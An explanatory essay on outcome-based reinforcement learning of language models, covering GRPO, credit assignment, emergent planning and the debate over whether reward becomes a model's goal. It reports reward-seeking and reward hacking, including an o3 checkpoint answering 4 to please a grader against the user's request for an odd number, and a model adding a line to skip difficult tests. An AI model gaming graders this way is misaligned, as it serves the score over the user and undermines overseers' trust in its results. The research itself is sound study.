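# Outcome-based reinforcement learning of language models, and whether it makes reward a goal

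## What does outcome-based training reinforce, and what does the model bring to it?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks whose results a person or program can score. The model makes several complete attempts at a task, a grader scores each result, and a training rule changes the model so that attempts like the higher-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use this method to build reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and agents, which also run code, search the web or operate other software.

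Developers intend the score as a stand-in for success at the task. But a language model has already learned a good deal about tests, scores and graders before this training starts, and it might come to aim at the score itself. Researchers disagree about how far the training pushes models that way. Their disagreement is easier to follow if we separate the very simple training rule from the more complex model it acts on.

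### Rollouts and rewards

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Pretraining sets the network's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A network that does this well has learned a lot about the text and what it describes, from grammar to how Python programs fail. The model writes by sampling a token, appending it to the text and repeating the process. Any intermediate working it writes before its answer is called its chain of thought.

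A rollout is one complete sampled attempt at a task, including the chain of thought, any tool use and the final answer. An outcome reward is a single score for the result of a rollout, such as 1 if the answer matches the known solution or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Intermediate steps don't get separate scores. The grader is whatever assigns the score, which may be a fixed program, a second neural network, a language model acting as judge, or a person.

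The method came into wide public use in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 models. OpenAI had released o1 some months earlier but had not published its training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a pretrained model on mathematics, coding and logic problems without first showing it worked solutions. The reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer (or code that passed a set of test cases) and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million scored rollouts. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

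### The training rule

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the tokens of a rollout, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces that rollout. Training tries to raise the average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right]$$

This average is a sum, over all possible rollouts, of probability times reward. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. That gives the REINFORCE rule, which dates from 1992:

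$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(R(x, y) - b\right) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Each term in the sum is the direction in which to move the parameters to make token $y_t$ more likely at that point in the text. The factor in front, the reward minus a baseline $b$, multiplies every term, so the update makes every token in the rollout more likely if the rollout scored above the baseline and less likely if it scored below. This kind of rule is called a policy gradient, where the "policy" is whatever turns situations into actions, here the language model.

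The rule never differentiates $R$. It uses only the number the grader returns, regardless of how the grader arrived at it, so the grader can be a compiler or a human.

The baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$, and subtracting the same constant for every token has no effect on average. A good baseline reduces the noise in the update. This matters for REINFORCE, whose estimate the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes as unbiased but high in variance.

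Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, took the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same question. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ rollouts, collects the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage is how far a rollout's reward is above or below its group's average, measured in standard deviations. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the earlier standard, instead trains a second network to estimate how much more reward an unfinished rollout will receive. This network is typically about as large as the model. PPO's advantages can therefore differ from token to token, although the network's estimates are hard to get right when only the last token is scored.

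GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can shift a token's probability, and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Apart from that penalty and some weighting by length, GRPO's first update after sampling is the REINFORCE gradient with $A_i$ in place of $R - b$.

### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a date is valid, and the grader is a set of unit tests that the model cannot see. Each test runs the function on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. The model produces eight rollouts and three pass. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. A passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and a failing one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77.

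Suppose that in two of the eight rollouts, the model writes a guess about what the tests check. In one, it writes that the tests probably include 29 February, and then handles leap years, which it would otherwise have left out. In the other, it writes that the tests probably include dates spelled out in words, and adds code for them. No test runs that code, but the rest of the function is correct, so this rollout also passes.

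| Rollout | Guess about the tests | What the guess did | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 February | prevented a bug | 1 | +1.29 |
| 2 | dates in words | nothing | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 | none | – | 1 | +1.29 |
| 4 to 8 | none | – | 0 | −0.77 |

Under outcome supervision, Shao and colleagues give every token in an output the same advantage. The useless guess in rollout 2 therefore gets +1.29, the same as the useful guess in rollout 1 and the line that looks up the length of the month. The update makes both guesses more likely. Because the model uses the same parameters on every other problem, the update may also make guesses about tests slightly more likely elsewhere.

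Even if guessing had no effect on success, both guessing rollouts would be among the three passing ones in 3 cases out of 28, or about 11% of the time. Chance reinforcement of this kind, as in rollout 2, should in principle average out. After the same preceding text, the model will sometimes write the guess and sometimes not. If the guess makes no difference, both continuations earn the same reward on average, and over enough rollouts the pushes towards one offset the pushes towards the other. The model can drift towards idle sentences for a while, but the rule steadily reinforces only sentences that raise the score, however they do so. These include a guess that reminds the model of leap years and one that leads it to hard-code the outputs the tests expect.

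In practice, long rollouts make it hard to work out which actions deserve credit for an outcome, a problem called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, gives reasoning rollout lengths of roughly 500 tokens for easy problems and more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agent rollouts are longer still, averaging about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one software-engineering setup. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, and the rule spreads it evenly over the whole rollout. In a failed attempt, a wrong tool call on the third turn therefore gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sensible actions after it.

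Zhang counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, that change how credit is assigned to individual actions. One of them, VinePPO, assigns finer credit by restarting the model from points in the middle of a rollout and comparing how the new continuations score. Continuations from just before and just after the useless guess in rollout 2 would succeed at about the same rate, so the guess would get little or no credit. This method requires a great many extra rollouts.

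Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how strongly a success is reinforced. If only one of the eight rollouts had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, double the figure above. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, this normalisation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. A rare success on a question the model usually fails is therefore reinforced especially strongly, even if it came from a trick. Some later variants drop the division, partly for this reason, which would leave +0.875 for the lone success and +0.625 for each of the three in the example. If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward.

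### A model-free rule acting on a model that can predict

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, sorts reinforcement learning methods partly by what they learn. A model-based method learns to predict what each action leads to and how much reward follows, then uses those predictions to choose actions, for instance by looking several steps ahead. "Model" here means a model of the environment, not a language model. A model-free method adjusts behaviour directly from scored experience, without making such predictions. GRPO's credit assignment is model-free. It converts the eight scores into eight advantages and multiplies each rollout's update by its advantage. It doesn't work out what would have happened to rollout 2 without its guess.

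The model normally doesn't see its reward during a rollout, and the reward affects it only through the weight update afterwards. The prompt template that DeepSeek-AI used for its first R1 model contained the question and an instruction to reason first and then answer, with tags for each part, but didn't mention a score. The grader ran after the rollout ended. Its score was used to compute the advantage, which scaled the change to the parameters. The next rollout began with slightly different parameters and no record of the previous score. In some cases the model does read something about its grading, since an agent may run some visible tests and see the results, or a prompt may describe how the grading works.

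A model trained this way never observes its reward. If it comes to think about that reward, the idea must come from what it already knew, from the prompt, or from an inference about what sort of task it is doing.

A pretrained model is well placed to make such inferences. Model-based choice means choosing an action by predicting what it would lead to, and a chain of thought can contain such a prediction, for example that the calling code will crash if a function returns nothing, so the function should return an empty list. The prediction draws on a world model, meaning internal knowledge that lets a system foresee the consequences of actions or events. A model can predict that a missing return value will break the calling code and still be poor at simulating a whole environment. Murphy notes that asking a pretrained language model for the next state of an environment given an action rarely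 works without further training.

Outcome-based training combines a model-free rule for assigning credit with behaviour that may include prediction and choice based on prediction. When a rollout succeeds because the model predicted something correctly, the update reinforces the act of predicting along with everything else in the rollout. Whether model-free training can create planning in a system that lacked it is a separate question.

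Researchers disagree about how much of that the training creates. DeepSeek-AI reported that the model learned to reflect, check its work and try alternatives during training without anyone teaching it to, and took this as a sign of what reinforcement learning can do. According to Murphy, many researchers dispute that reading, and the general view is that the base model had already seen this kind of reasoning in its pretraining text. In one experiment that Murphy cites, the same sort of training failed to produce these patterns in a base model that lacked them. The way the training works also supports this view, since a policy gradient acts only on rollouts that the model sampled. If none of the eight attempts at the date function had contained a guess about the tests, the update could not have reinforced one.

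### What would count as pursuing reward

Every successful training run raises the model's score, so a rising score cannot show that the model has reward as its goal. A model could act in ways that reliably earn reward without representing reward at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a model reward-seeking only if it represents its grader, or the reward signal or oversight process, and its beliefs about that grader guide what it does. In the paper, "grader" includes the scorer of an evaluation and a monitor watching a deployed model.

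The second condition is causal, so an experiment can test it. The experimenter keeps the task fixed, changes only what the model believes the grader rewards, and checks whether the behaviour changes to match. The change has to make the grader's criteria conflict with what the user or developer wants. If the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, a model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader produce the same outputs, so observing their behaviour can't distinguish them.

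Under this definition, a model can pursue reward without mentioning it in its chain of thought. It can also pursue reward to a greater or lesser degree, and only in some settings. For example, a model might think hard about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training and not at all in casual conversation. The definition leaves open whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. That seems reasonable for a first measurement, since both kinds of model would do what the grader rewards while their work is being graded.

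In one transcript of this behaviour, a user asked a late training checkpoint (a saved copy) of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray-looking block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues say they chose their transcripts for effect, so this one illustrates the behaviour but doesn't show how often it occurs.

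Reward-seeking is often confused with reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, whatever the motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post by Højmark and colleagues, gives the example of a model that has learned always to add a line telling the test software to skip difficult tests. This is reward hacking, but it could be a habit that involves no thought of a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may simply do the task well if its grader is hard to fool.

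*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario it has been given. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. In one of the paper's experiments, a model given an impossible programming task reasoned in its chain of thought about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted, and whether they would catch its way around the requirements. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if it is incorrect. It need not lead to bad behaviour, since a model can speculate about the grader and then ignore it, or even act against what it thinks the grader will reward. A model can also seek reward without metagaming if the scenario itself states who is grading and on what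 basis.

Both guesses in the date example are metagaming, provided the user's request did not mention tests. Neither is reward hacking, since both functions do what the user asked. Whether either is reward-seeking depends on what the model would have written if it had believed that the tests reward accepting 30 February, which the transcript cannot show.

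## Can a training rule that does not plan produce a model that plans?

A policy gradient doesn't predict what an action will lead to, but the network it trains might. Several groups have found signs of planning in the behavior or internal activity of networks trained with model-free rules. This bears on whether reward can become a goal. A system that predicts consequences could adjust to a new scoring rule as soon as it learns of the change, while one that only repeats what has scored well can't adjust until it has been scored under the new rule.

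### A test from animal psychology

Psychologists faced the same problem when studying rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects and wants the food, or out of habit. As long as the food keeps coming, its behavior looks the same in both cases.

Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe outcome devaluation, the standard way to tell model-based from model-free decision making. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food unattractive, for instance by injecting the rat with lithium chloride after it eats, which makes it feel ill. The rat then gets the lever back, but no food arrives during the test, so it can't learn by pressing that the result is now unpleasant. If it presses less, it must have combined what it already knew about the lever bringing food with what it already knew about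 the food no longer being worth having.

Rats with moderate training press less, while rats with extensive training keep pressing. A variant of the test changes what the action leads to but not the value of the outcome.

Drummond and Niv identify the flexible behaviour with model-based control and the habit with model-free control. A model-free learner of the kind they describe stores a single value for each action, the total reward expected to follow, with no record of which outcomes make up that total. If it is told that the road home is blocked, it can't work out how much to lower the value of taking that road. The value changes only after it takes the road and gets less reward than expected.

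The same animal can show both habitual and goal-directed control. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes another experiment, in which rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. After the rats had eaten their fill, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. The paper treats the two kinds of control as ends of what is probably a spectrum, and that seems the right way to think about networks too.

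Researchers can test for reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues define it, in the same way. They can change what a model believes its grader rewards and check whether the model's behaviour changes before any new scores alter its weights.

### Learning to learn

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, on long series of related problems, with a new problem in each episode. At every step, the network received its previous action and the reward for it. The training rule was a policy gradient with a learned baseline, so it was model-free in the same sense as PPO.

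After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the networks new problems. The networks still improved within each episode. Since the weights were fixed, this learning had to happen in the networks' internal state. In this effect, called meta-reinforcement learning, a slow outer rule adjusts the weights until the network itself carries out a faster inner learning procedure. Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, compared the two on one task and found that the inner procedure's learning rate was thousands of times higher than the outer rule's, which was 0.00005.

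The inner procedure can look a lot like planning. In one of the 2016 experiments, the network chose among eleven options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. One hidden target arm gave a reward of 5, and nine arms gave 1. The last arm gave at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm was the target. On the first of five pulls, a blind guess among the other ten arms would earn 1.4 on average, while the informative arm would earn only 0.55. The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then pulled the target arm every time.

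A second experiment used the two-step task, which neuroscientists designed to separate model-based from model-free choice. The player first picks one of two actions. Action A leads to room 1 three times in four and to room 2 otherwise, and action B does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the player picks B, lands in room 1, the less likely outcome, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat B, because a reward followed B. A player who uses knowledge of the task switches to A, the better route to room 1, and the frozen network behaved like this player.

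The links between actions and rooms never changed across episodes, so training could have fixed a habit such as "if room 1 gave a reward, choose A", which produces the same behaviour without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues suspected that their network worked in roughly this way. The 2018 paper went further by analysing how rewards from several earlier trials influenced choices. The network resembled rats whose pattern of choices, according to Wang and Kurth-Nelson, rules out one alternative model-free mechanism. Its reward prediction errors (the differences between the reward it got and the reward it expected) also closely tracked those of a model-based algorithm, with an $r^2$ of 0.89, and did not track those of a model-free one at all.

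### A bandit whose arms swap

A smaller example shows why a model-free rule would favour such an inner procedure. In a two-armed bandit, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%, and there is a 2% chance before each round that the arms swap places.

The first network is trained with no input. If left is the good arm during training, the network learns to pull left. Once its weights are frozen, it keeps pulling left even after the arms swap. Over a long run, each arm is the good one half the time, so the network's average reward is 0.5 per pull.

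Now give a recurrent network its past actions and rewards, and train it through many swaps. The best it can do is keep track of how likely it is that the arms have swapped. Suppose left was certainly the good arm a moment ago, so the chance that it has just become the bad one is 2%. The network pulls left and gets nothing. A failure is nine times as likely on the bad arm as on the good one, so by Bayes' rule

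$$P(\text{swapped} \mid \text{one failure}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 0.16$$

Before the next pull the arms may swap again, which raises this figure to about 0.17. If the second pull of left also fails,

$$P(\text{swapped} \mid \text{two failures}) \approx \frac{0.17 \times 0.9}{0.17 \times 0.9 + 0.83 \times 0.1} \approx 0.65$$

After one failure, left is still worth about 0.77 on the next pull and right only 0.23. After two, left is worth 0.39 and right 0.61, so the network should switch. If the second pull had been rewarded, the estimate would have dropped straight back to about 2%. Pulling either arm gives the same amount of information here, so there is never a reason to pull the worse-looking one just to learn. A player who follows this calculation earns roughly 0.85 per pull.

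The outer rule only makes sequences of pulls more likely when they score well, without doing any of this arithmetic. Sequences that respond to failures in this way score better than ones that don't. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) states that a network trained like this approximates the best possible policy if it is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum, but real training guarantees neither. Still, Wang and colleagues trained a network on a closely related problem, with payouts that shifted quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. With its weights frozen, the network beat several standard algorithms and adapted faster in the episodes where payouts shifted faster.

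Switching after two failures doesn't pass the devaluation test, though, because the network needed two new unrewarded pulls before it changed. It could also be following a rule of thumb about consecutive failures. A task that Wang and Kurth-Nelson borrowed from experiments on monkeys is a better match for the test. Only one of two targets gives a reward at any time, and the rewarded target occasionally switches. When the network encountered a change in one target's reward, its estimate of the other target's value changed too, before it had tried that target again, because it had learned that the two rewards were linked.

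Some people conclude from examples like these that such a network has reward as its goal, but that is a separate dispute about what goals the training rule gives a model.

Unlike language models, the bandit network also receives its last reward as an input. When Wang and colleagues removed that input, performance fell to chance. Wang and Kurth-Nelson say the effect appears only when the inputs carry information about recent actions and rewards, although any signal that reliably accompanies reward would work.

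A language model in outcome-based training usually does not see its past scores, so training cannot teach it to respond to them. Training could teach it to respond to features of the prompt that correlate with how the grader scores, such as the format of a coding problem. Beyond that, the model has to infer how the grader scores from what it already knows. Coding agents that can read the results of visible tests fall between models that see their scores and models that do not.

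### Plans inside the network

Clever habits can produce behaviour that resembles planning, so some researchers have looked for plans in the networks' internal activity. Most of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable, and thinking ahead helps.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent whose recurrent network runs its layers three times before each move. For the agent to count as planning, they required it to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

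To find the plans, the researchers trained linear classifiers to read the network's activity at each square and predict what would happen there later, such as whether the agent would push a box off that square and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the board. Across the grid, their predictions traced routes between boxes and targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves at the start of a level. Sometimes the agent started on an obvious route and then dropped it for a longer one that worked, which the researchers take as evidence that it evaluates plans. This is the weakest part of their case because it rests on examples.

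The evidence that the plans affect behaviour is much stronger. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then edited the network's activity to represent the long route. The agent took the long route itself in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited, and pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded about 30% of the time or less.

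Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed another network of the same design and identified part of its planning mechanism. Some channels in its internal state hold the planned moves for each square. The weights connecting these channels encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a learned model of the game. Where a planned path runs into a wall, negative values travel back along it and erase the last few steps, so that an alternative can form. When the researchers wiped the stored contents of the 59 planning channels at each step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to 37 other channels. Strengthening the weights that extend paths also enabled the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level.

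A model-free rule can produce planning in a network that did not plan before training, but how often this happens is much less clear. Planning helps a great deal in Sokoban, and the network's internal grid lines up with the board, which makes it easy to store a plan square by square. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

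In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train recurrent networks in ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 grid where an agent looks for food and water, sleeps and avoids predators, and sees only its immediate surroundings. They then froze the weights and tested the networks in new arenas. The agents explored in widening loops, then began returning to food patches they had found earlier. In a post about the work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report that a decoder could predict an agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from its internal state.

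They take this as a strong sign of planning, even though the agent wasn't trained to predict the future. But the agent was also trained to track its current position, which made its internal state more map-like. And an agent that follows regular routes has a predictable future whether or not it plans. Decoding can't distinguish these cases without the kind of editing that Bush and colleagues did.

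### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however it was trained.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the term "world model" still surprisingly ambiguous, with uses that range from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, where $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Knowing only the current state of the world does not count as having a world model in this sense.

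Their environment has a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions to choose from, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. Goals can be chained together, such as "reach this state, then that one", and the number of steps in the chain is the goal's depth. The main assumption is competence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent succeeds at least $(1-\delta)$ times as often as the best possible agent would. The theorem then says that one can recover estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ from the agent's choices alone, with error at most

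$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof offers the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a button opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent must bring about either "in 100 presses the door opens at most 30 times" or "it opens more than 30 times", and it can choose which. A competent agent chooses the likelier one. Repeating this with 31, 32 and so on shows where its choice switches, which reveals the probability whether or not the agent represents that number explicitly.

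For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Even for a poor agent with $\delta = 0.9$, the bound falls to 0.07 if the agent performs that well up to depth 1,001. An agent that maintains such performance on long tasks must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needn't have learned anything about the transitions.

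No real agent is competent at every goal, but the proof relies on competence at only a small set of simple goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model was accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. It became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment.

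Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows the agent's policy encodes a world model, but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also guarantees a model only of the environment in which the agent is competent. If that environment consists of files and programs, and the grader runs outside it after the rollout has ended, the theorem gives no reason to expect a model of the grader.

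### Language models

A language model learns to make predictions during pretraining, and when it writes one in its chain of thought, anyone can read and check it. It is harder to tell whether the prediction determined what the model did next, or whether the model makes plans it never writes down.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku planning without writing the plan down. When they asked it for rhyming couplets, its internal activity represented words that could end the second line before it began writing that line, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When they suppressed the representation of that word, the model ended the line differently, and when they inserted another word, it often wrote a line that led up to it. This is the same kind of evidence as in Sokoban, although the plan extends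 only to the end of one line.

Predicting how actions change a world is a different skill, and language models have a mixed record at it. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict the next state of a text game from the current state and an action. GPT-4 predicted the direct effects of actions better than changes that happen on their own, such as water heating up on a stove, and it was too unreliable to replace the game's code. This agrees with Murphy's remark that pretrained models rarely make good simulators without further training. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is a poor guide to how well current models would do.

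More generally, a network can give good answers without having learned a coherent model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained the kind of network used in language models on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. It gave valid directions almost every time. But when they reconstructed the street map implied by its outputs, the map contained streets that don't exist and couldn't exist, and the network's performance dropped sharply when they forced it to take detours.

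That network trained only on routes, whereas a large language model can draw on much broader knowledge. If the same pattern held in a language model, though, its foresight would be uneven. It might accurately predict what a familiar kind of unit test will check but be badly wrong about a grader unlike any it has read about.

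## Does the training rule by itself make reward the model's goal?

If a model-free rule can produce a network that plans, reward seems the obvious goal for it to plan toward. A standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". As late as 2022, prominent writers on AI risk assumed that a capable enough system trained this way would have reward as its goal and try to take control of whatever delivers it.

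Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that the assumption that training makes reward the agent's goal misreads the mathematics. Turner, who had written a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, had once believed it too. The essay calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, a cleaning robot of this kind would press its own reward button instead of picking up the rubbish. The definition concerns only what the agent chooses, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally.

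### Reward as a multiplier

Turner's argument starts from the training rule. In the REINFORCE update, the reward $R$ appears only in the factor $R - b$, which scales the step. Nothing in the rule gives the model a concept of $R$ or a desire for more of it.

In GRPO, even the size of the reward doesn't affect the updates. Suppose the grader for the date function gave 10 for a pass and −5 for a failure, instead of 1 and 0. The group's mean and standard deviation would change to match, and every rollout would keep its old advantage of +1.29 or −0.77. The updates depend only on how each rollout compared with the others in its group.

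In Turner's account, rewards "chisel" ways of thinking into the network. Suppose a person trains the cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. The robot's network is presumably processing the rubbish, the bin and its own arm at those moments, so the updates strengthen routines like grabbing rubbish when it comes into view. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. It could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason for it to do so. Pressing would make it more likely to press again, and its training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of being updated.

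Turner first made the stronger claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but withdrew that wording in November 2022 as untrue in general. A gradient step raises the probability of the sampled tokens by changing whatever parameters affect it, and some of those changes may let a feature that the network already computes, but has not used, influence its output. A network might represent that it is taking a test without this affecting its behaviour, and training could then connect the two. That alone would give the network a habit triggered by tests without making it want to score well on them.

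The essay also describes how an agent could become a reward optimizer. Reward reinforces the thoughts behind an action, so someone who buys pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be, rather than that the shop is nearby, becomes a little more inclined to act for reward. The most direct route starts from an agent that already makes some of its decisions this way. Turner noted that using a pretrained language model would change the starting point for reinforcement learning, but had not yet tried to analyse how. A later note restricts the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, a category that includes GRPO.

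### Does selection for reward produce a desire for it?

Turner argues that a model need not end up wanting reward just because training keeps whatever gets more reward. By the same reasoning, people should want genetic fitness because evolution selected for it, but they mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward.

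Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but only if the learner keeps trying every action. Turner points out that under those conditions a learning algorithm could force a person to cross the world to take cocaine. Real agents don't explore that exhaustively. An agent that understands how a drug or a reward button would change its motives even has a reason to avoid it, because afterwards the agent would no longer pursue what it cares about now.

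In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that, in practice, completing the task is not always what earns reward. A policy of choosing whatever seems likely to earn reward will therefore tend to outscore a policy of trying to do the task, and gradient descent should tend to find the higher-scoring policy. Suppose one programming problem in fifty has a faulty test. A model that always works out what the tests accept could score 100%, while one that always writes the correct program would score 98%, and the faulty problems would push training towards the first. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, answered that regularization (a built-in preference in training for simpler or smaller changes) could favour a policy that scores slightly lower.

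Christiano's objection is the strongest in the exchange, because it identifies the cases where reward diverges from the things that usually accompany it. The pressure towards pursuing reward depends on how often those cases occur, and on whether the model ever tries aiming at reward. Wei Dai, another commenter, imagined an agent that sees its reward as an input, notices that the number depends on its behaviour and wonders whether to try to raise it. Even if it decides against this at first, a small change that flipped the decision would bring in more reward, so training should make that change. Quintin Pope, who had helped Turner develop the essay's ideas, replied that a policy gradient can't favour the decision to pursue reward if the agent never samples it.

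Pope is right about the rule, but a long training run samples so many rollouts that it can include even rare behavior. The run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored about 5.3 million rollouts. If a model aimed at reward in only one rollout per million, the updates in that run would still have about five examples to act on.

### Gwern's reply

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made a different objection, that even if the training rule doesn't pursue reward, it may still build an inner procedure that does. Gwern's example is a recurrent network trained on the switching bandit, which moves to whichever arm now gives more reward even though its weights are frozen. Similarly, evolution doesn't plan, but it produced people who plan how to win at Go. Gwern adds that, conversely, an algorithm that plans can train a system that doesn't pursue reward.

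This defeats any version of Turner's claim that rests on the training rule alone. It doesn't show that the bandit network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because in a bandit getting the reward is the task, so the network never has to choose between them. Gwern and Turner also disagreed about AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which searches through possible moves. Gwern holds that it optimizes reward, and notes that such programs give up territory when ahead if this makes a win safer, because only winning is rewarded. Turner answers that the search relies on a learned estimate of each position, which was shaped by reward but isn't the reward itself. Turner's definition can't settle this case either, because in Go the program gets the reward by winning.

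Gwern has gone further, saying that Turner's essay covers a largely obsolete class of agents, and that language models do optimize reward because they learned from text written by people who plan. Gwern is right that training no longer starts from a blank network, but overlooks that developers still train reasoning models with policy gradients. Imitating planners could teach a model to plan, but people plan for all sorts of ends, so it doesn't follow that the model would plan to get reward.

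### Narrower readings

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* restates Turner's claim more cautiously, saying that a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily act to maximize the reward function. Hardly anyone could deny this, but it is much weaker than Turner's prediction that agents will not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily". The title refers to the people who design the algorithms, who want high reward and keep the methods that deliver it. Turner accepted that they do this but thought this human selection was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

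A commenter on that post pointed out that the slogan can mean several things. The "target" might be something like the original reward function, or the number the reward module outputs. "Optimizing" it might mean explicitly valuing it, or only behaving as if it were valued. The claim might also concern today's systems or systems at any scale. Some of these readings can be true while others are false. For example, a model could never tamper with its reward module and still write whatever passes its tests.

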